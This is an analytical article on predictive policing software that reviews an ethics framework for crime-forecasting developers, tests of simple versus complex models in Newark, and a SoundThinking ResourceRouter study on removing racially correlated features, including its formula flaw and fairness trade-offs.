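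A time limit on each visit is easier to apply. The rule that officers stay no more than 10 to 15 minutes in a hot spot comes from research that the criminologist Christopher Koper published in 1995. Many departments already follow it, Purves told Northwestern Engineering, and developers could stop giving officers credit for patrols that exceed the limit. But the rule doesn't limit the number of visits, so four cars that each stay for 15 minutes still add up to an hour of police attention. Purves and Jenkins concede that nobody knows how often officers should return.

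Developers can also add data on the physical environment, such as the locations of bus stops. Because patrols don't change these features, including them dilutes the effect of past policing on the forecast. But they can create a second feedback loop. A bus stop may stay in place for decades, and a model that associates bus stops with robbery will keep marking the street as high-risk even after robberies there have stopped. If such features are more common in minority neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods will also get more of the extra patrols. Purves and Jenkins describe this loop as speculative and say they are still investigating it.

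Officers could check whether a building in the data is still abandoned, which would make the forecasts more current. But Purves and Jenkins warn that patchy patrol notes could be worse than useless, and residents may resent police who seem to be surveying their street.

### What officers see and do

Officers often distrust forecasts, and one officer in Los Angeles called PredPol "just witchcraft". Purves and Jenkins think a short explanation of each forecast would help. It could also change how officers behave, because an officer who hears that a stadium car park is full of unattended cars will arrive in a different frame of mind from one who hears about armed burglaries. Jenkins told Peña that officers who get no explanation may arrive on high alert, expecting to see a crime.

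Purves and Jenkins advise developers to show officers only information likely to improve their behaviour. This is reasonable for trivia such as the phase of the moon, but harder to follow when the information is alarming and true. A warning about armed burglars may make officers more aggressive towards residents, yet withholding it could put the officers in danger. Purves and Jenkins don't say what a developer should do in that case.

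Purves and Jenkins are clearer about tactics. They say police should generally prefer activities other than enforcement, such as talking to shopkeepers, telling a homeowner that the garage is open, or reporting broken street lights. A visible parked police car may slow traffic about as well as stopping drivers does, and it produces no new stop records to feed back into the model.

Purves and Jenkins count a car parked visibly for 10 to 15 minutes as enforcement, so their advice to prefer other activities conflicts with their advice to use Koper's rule, which is about this kind of patrol. The research doesn't settle which advice should take priority. According to the National Academies, Youngsub Lee of University College London told the workshop that a review of 161 studies had found only six that tested forecasting in randomised field trials. Lee concluded from those six that the response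 has to suit the prediction. In one, crime fell by 19.8%, but police had combined changes to the physical surroundings with arrests and patrols, so it is hard to know which helped.

Some systems let an officer or analyst add a patrol box by hand. This can be useful when there is a festival or a tip about gang retaliation that the model can't take into account. But an officer could also leave a box on an apartment building for months to harass the tenants. Purves and Jenkins suggest highlighting these boxes in reports, requiring a senior officer to approve and renew them, and checking for unusual numbers of them. In their appendix summary they are much stricter, telling developers to limit such changes unless they are certain that there is no risk of bias or misuse. Probably no developer could meet that standard, so the controls in the main text are more workable.

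Vendors should also set "red lines", or uses they won't support. Purves told Northwestern Engineering that some companies had already refused to forecast loitering or drug possession for police. Such refusals protect residents without a new law, but a department can look for a less scrupulous vendor, and a company can relax its red lines when sales are poor.

Purves and Jenkins recommend that developers appoint a chief ethics officer, give staff confidential ways to raise concerns, train new employees in ethics and run regular ethics checks during development. They don't give the ethics officer the power to stop a release. Certification by an independent body would be a stronger check, but company representatives at the project's workshop considered it too slow and expensive.

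### Are simple models accurate enough?

The appendix also advises developers to prefer models that people can interpret, or that at least show which features matter most, such as linear and tree-based models. The tree-based category is very broad. It includes XGBoost, a popular method that can combine hundreds of small decision trees, too many for anyone to understand how the model makes its predictions by reading them.

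Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026), in *From Data to Action*, measured what would be lost by adopting a stricter preference. They divided Newark, New Jersey, into squares 1,000 feet on a side and forecast whether each would have a given type of crime in a given month. They limited three models to ten elements each, such as coefficients or rules.

For aggravated assault and homicide, these models scored between 0.82 and 0.84, compared with 0.85 for XGBoost and 0.86 for the best model. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random case with a crime than to a random case without one. The gap was wider at the top of the ranking, the part police would use. When each model flagged the riskiest 10% of cases, the two complex models found 37% and 39% of the cases with a crime, and the simple models found 31% to 33%. An older method that relied mainly on past crime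 in and around each square found 32%.

A simple model therefore seems to lose little accuracy, though these were monthly forecasts and a patrol shift lasts only hours. One of the simple models is a scorecard that gives a point for the share of residents born in the United States, another for single householders, and five points to each of two particular squares, whatever happens there. A model that people can read may still be unfair, but a resident who read this scorecard could immediately object to the use of demographic data and to the permanent penalty on two places. The same patterns would be much harder to find in XGBoost's 500 trees.

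### Who follows the advice?

All of the project's recommendations are voluntary. Purves and Jenkins leave legislation to others and say little about privacy. They advise departments to remind officers that being in a high-risk area isn't enough to make a person suspicious. Courts may do little to enforce this. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh told the National Academies workshop that constitutional limits on searches are unlikely to restrain predictive algorithms, because the standard of reasonable suspicion is flexible and courts let police combine many kinds of evidence.

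Many of the recommendations also identify a trade-off without resolving it. Forecasts that are too high expose innocent people to unnecessary stops, while those that are too low leave victims without protection. Purves and Jenkins tell developers and police to consider residents' priorities and be ready to justify their choice, but they don't say how many extra stops would be too many. A single limit would be hard to defend because cities differ, but without any limit, two departments could make opposite choices and both say they had followed the framework.

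There is little evidence that anyone has adopted the framework. In 2023 Jenkins told Northwestern Engineering that the researchers were talking to a major developer about testing some of the recommendations. The companies that refused to forecast nuisance crimes and the departments that used Koper's rule did so before the framework came out, so they show that parts of the advice are practical but not that the framework changed anything. Jenkins had modest hopes, telling Peña that readers who don't adopt the whole document might still pick out a few simple practices, and that residents might learn what to ask a department that wants to buy the software.

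## Can racially correlated data be removed without losing accuracy?

A forecasting model can treat neighbourhoods differently by race without using race as an input. If a city's Black residents mostly rent their homes and its white residents mostly own theirs, a model that uses the share of rented homes is also using a rough indicator of where Black people live. Poverty and household income can stand in for race in the same way. Leaving out officer-discovered crime doesn't solve this, because these figures come from the census, not the police.

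Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find and remove racially correlated features in SoundThinking's ResourceRouter in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*. The project's two leaders were among the paper's five authors. The preprint came out in January 2024, almost two years before the journal version. It includes code and full tables of results, which are useful because the text sometimes doesn't match them.

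### How the method works

The method needs two numbers for each feature. Gain is how much the feature helps the model predict, as a share of the help it gets from all features, so a feature with a gain of 0.1 does a tenth of the work. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is how closely the feature tracks the share of residents who belong to a given racial or ethnic group. The method then has six steps:

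1. Train the model on every feature and measure each one's gain.
2. Measure each feature's correlation with the chosen group.
3. Remove features with a strong correlation but little gain. They do little harm now, but the model might rely on them once others are gone.
4. Remove any feature whose gain and correlation together put it above a set limit.
5. Retrain the model on the features that remain.
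6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no feature is above the limit or the model has lost too much accuracy.

The preprint gives a toy example that starts with 20 features. The first round removes six that are over the limit, including the one with the second-highest gain. The retrained model relies more heavily on the remaining 14, which pushes one more feature over the limit. After that feature is removed and the model is retrained on 13, none is over the limit and the process stops.

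In the real test, step 3 removed features with a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction and a gain below 0.1. (The methods section has "above 0.1", but the code and the list of steps both use low gain.) Step 4 used this formula, where *g* is gain and *c* is correlation:

score = [ln(2 + 10*gc* + 20*gc*³) − 0.69] ÷ 2

The researchers tried limits of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3. At the strictest limit, 0.05, a feature with a correlation of 0.3 must be removed if its gain is above about 0.06. The loosest limit raises that threshold to about 0.46.

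The formula has a flaw, at least in the published code, because it keeps the correlation's sign. A feature that is reliably low where Black residents live predicts race as well as one that is reliably high, but the formula scores them differently. A feature with a gain of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.3 scores 0.052, so the strictest limit removes it. If the correlation were −0.3, the feature would score −0.055 and stay.

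The results suggest that this affected the test. At the Midwestern agency, the white share of the population falls almost exactly as the non-white share rises, so a rule that ignored the sign of a correlation should have treated the two almost identically. In the gunfire models at the strictest limit, step 4 removed features for up to five rounds when the researchers used the non-white share, but removed nothing when they used the white share.

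### What the test found

The researchers used ResourceRouter models from four unnamed police agencies, one each in the West, Midwest, Southeast and Northeast. The software divides a city into 250-metre squares and estimates the risk of a crime in each square during each police shift. The researchers held back the last six months of data and measured accuracy with AUC (area under the curve), the same ranking score used in the Newark study of simple models. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

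The tables list 23 combinations of agency, crime and limit, though the text mentions 24. The researchers ran 21 of them ten times each, one six times and one twice. They did this separately for the Black, Hispanic, white and non-white shares of the population.

One sentence in the preprint has the removal of features "did significantly degrade" performance, while the abstract and the very next sentence have the opposite. The tables make it clear that the word "not" is missing. These are average AUC scores from some of the tests in which removal went furthest:

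| Agency and crime | Group | Before removal | Lowest after removal | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, gunfire | Hispanic | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| West, robbery | Black | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.908 |
| Midwest, gunfire | Black | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Southeast, violent crime | Black | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Northeast, burglary | Hispanic | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| Northeast, car theft | Hispanic | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.871 |

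The robbery score fell to 0.861 in a single run and recovered in the next round, so the drop is probably noise. The drop for burglary in the Northeast is larger than the normal variation between runs, but it is only about one percentage point.

The features that most often passed the 0.5 cut-off were the share of people below the poverty line, the share of homes that are rented, and median household income. Less obvious features passed it too, often distance to a motorway and, in some gunfire models, the slope of the ground. The list varied between cities and crimes, so a developer can't use one list of suspect features everywhere.

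The result is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers had added features for the method to remove. Nine of the 19 census features in the test, including the share of people in poverty, weren't in the live product, so it isn't surprising that the model could do without them. The test still had some value because the live product does use median income and the share of rented homes.

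In most runs, there was also nothing to remove at step 4. The researchers put the models through the whole process 872 times, and at least one feature exceeded the limit in only 322 of those runs (37%). No feature ever exceeded the loosest limit. Einarsson and colleagues report that only 3.9% of runs reached the maximum of five rounds, but they count every retraining as a separate run. Of the 872 full runs, 13% reached the maximum.

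The runs that went several rounds are the best evidence for the method. They show that many racially correlated features in this model are redundant because other features supply the same predictive information. ResourceRouter has about 150 features, so a system with only a few might lose much more accuracy by removing the racially correlated ones.

### Three kinds of fairness

Whether removing features makes the forecasts fairer depends on what counts as fair. Suppose a city has 100 mostly Black blocks and 100 mostly white blocks, and a model gives each block either a 50% risk of burglary or no risk. Police flag every block with a 50% risk.

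| | Mostly Black blocks | Mostly white blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a burglary | 20 | 10 |
| Blocks that police flag | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged blocks with a burglary | 20 | 10 |
| Quiet blocks that police flag | 20 of 80 (25%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |

The model is calibrated, meaning a risk score is equally reliable for both groups. Half the flagged blocks in each group have a burglary. The model fails demographic parity, which requires flagging the same share of blocks in each group. It also fails equalised odds, which requires flagging the same share of blocks with burglaries in both groups, and the same share of blocks without them. The model meets the first requirement but not the second.

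The department could achieve demographic parity by flagging 30 blocks in each group. It would have to replace ten risky blocks in the Black neighbourhoods with ten low-risk blocks in the white neighbourhoods. The flagged blocks would then contain about 25 burglaries instead of 30.

These standards conflict because the burglary rates differ and the forecast is imperfect. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) examines such trade-offs across criminal justice. In experiments reported in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), standard methods for making models fairer that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to make the model less accurate.

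Einarsson and colleagues adopt demographic parity as their standard because critics of crime forecasting usually complain about unequal police attention, not unequal error rates. They leave strict parity to future work, but Mohler, Raje and colleagues had already pursued it directly in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018). That paper penalised a model during training when a group's share of patrols differed from its share of the population. The method could make the two shares match, but the model became less accurate and patrols could prevent less crime.

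The loss of accuracy may be large. In *New preprint*, the criminologist Wheeler (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which perfect equality reduces patrol efficiency from 30 crimes to 17. He thinks a police department might more realistically promise that forecasts won't worsen existing racial disparities.

### Would patrols go anywhere different?

Einarsson and colleagues changed which features the model used, whereas Mohler and colleagues changed where patrols would go. Einarsson and colleagues don't report where patrols would have gone before and after their change, so they never measure the kind of fairness they adopt. Their study doesn't contradict Mohler and colleagues' study, because removing a suspect feature can leave the map almost the same.

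The stable AUC scores are, if anything, a reason to suspect that this happened. If recorded crime differs between neighbourhoods, moving patrols towards demographic parity should usually reduce accuracy somewhat. The scores don't prove it, because two quite different maps can have the same AUC, and some of the removed features may have added bias without improving prediction.

Einarsson and colleagues raise the same worry. They think removing many features over several rounds makes the remaining ones less likely to encode the same information, but they don't test this. Their method checks features one at a time, so it can miss what several reveal together. Suppose eight features are uncorrelated with one another, and each has a gain of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.3 with the Black share of the population. All eight would pass the strictest limit, yet together they would explain 72% of the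 variation in that share.

ResourceRouter's features include the row and column of each square on the map and its distances to hospitals, fire stations, motorways and dozens of other places. Even if a developer removes the row and column, a few of these distances together are enough to work out roughly where a square is. In a segregated city, location is strongly correlated with residents' race.

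Data on past crime can also correlate with race. In one car theft model, a measure of thefts over the previous year correlated above 0.5 with the Hispanic share of the population. Einarsson and colleagues argue that crime data shouldn't be removed merely because of such a correlation if independent evidence shows that crime really is concentrated in those places. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with demographic parity, which requires equal patrols even where crime rates differ. It also doesn't address Purves's argument that accurate forecasts can still be unfair.

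The researchers measured accuracy against calls for service, which they used as a stand-in for crime, so a high AUC means that the model predicts calls well. If residents of one area distrust the police and rarely call, a model that underestimates crime there will score better than one that corrects for the missing calls. The researchers also don't explain in the preprint where their gunfire records come from. SoundThinking is best known for microphones that detect gunshots, and records from those would exist only in the areas where a city had installed them.

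AUC also covers every square in the city, but officers see only the riskiest few. In Newark, small differences in AUC went with larger differences among the riskiest cases. The ResourceRouter test has no comparable figure for the riskiest squares, so removing features could have reduced accuracy on the officers' map more than the tables indicate.

### ResourceRouter's other safeguards

The preprint lists five features of ResourceRouter that are meant to limit bias and excessive policing:

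- It mainly forecasts what the FBI calls Part I crimes, such as robbery and burglary, which victims or other citizens usually report.
- It draws on several theories of crime instead of assuming that one is right.
- Officers see a 15-minute timer and a count of visits for each patrol area. After a visit, the software blocks the area for a set time.
- It gives more weight to violent crimes than to less harmful ones.
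- It records where officers went, for how long and what tactics they used, so that supervisors can review their patrols.

SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2023) adds that the company will "endeavor" not to model most Part II crimes, such as drug offences and prostitution, with exceptions for simple assault and vandalism. It also rules out crimes that patrols don't affect, such as domestic violence and shoplifting, and "obvious locations" such as housing projects.

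Much of this matches the advice of Purves and Jenkins, especially the choice of crimes, the time limit and the pause between visits. But the crime policy dates from May 2023, three months before the framework, and the research behind the time limit is decades older than both. A ShotSpotter manager also attended the project's 2022 workshop, so the company and the project may have influenced each other.

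The match is incomplete in two ways. None of the five safeguards involves choosing patrol areas partly at random, and ResourceRouter uses the locations of bus stops, which Purves and Jenkins suspect can keep a street marked as high-risk after crime there has fallen. The preprint describes what the timer and the visit count are for, but has no data on whether officers leave when the time is up.

### What SoundThinking's involvement gave and cost

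Two of the five authors, Simen Oestmo and Lester Wollman, worked for SoundThinking. The preprint lists their employer under the title but has no competing-interests statement.

Their involvement gave the project details about a commercial system that outside critics rarely get. The preprint lists the system's features, shows which ones are in the live product, and includes the model's settings and the code for the test. A resident can learn from it that the software uses median household income, and anyone who reads the programming language R can find the problem with negative correlations in the code.

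The drawback is that the company's staff helped to test its own product. In the acknowledgements, Oestmo and Wollman thank a third person for help with the formula used to choose which features to remove, so the two probably helped to design it. The agencies are anonymous and their crime data isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

The preprint's account of earlier research also favors the product. It quotes the Philadelphia trial as finding "substantial benefits" for property crime when police used marked cars, but doesn't mention that the result wasn't statistically significant. A footnote does disclose that the trial's software, HunchLab, became the basis of ResourceRouter.

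The authors are more candid about their results. They call the study exploratory, admit that patrols might still go to the same places, and ask for randomised trials. SoundThinking could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the racial make-up of the areas its software flagged before and after the racially correlated data was removed. It could do this without naming an agency or releasing crime records.
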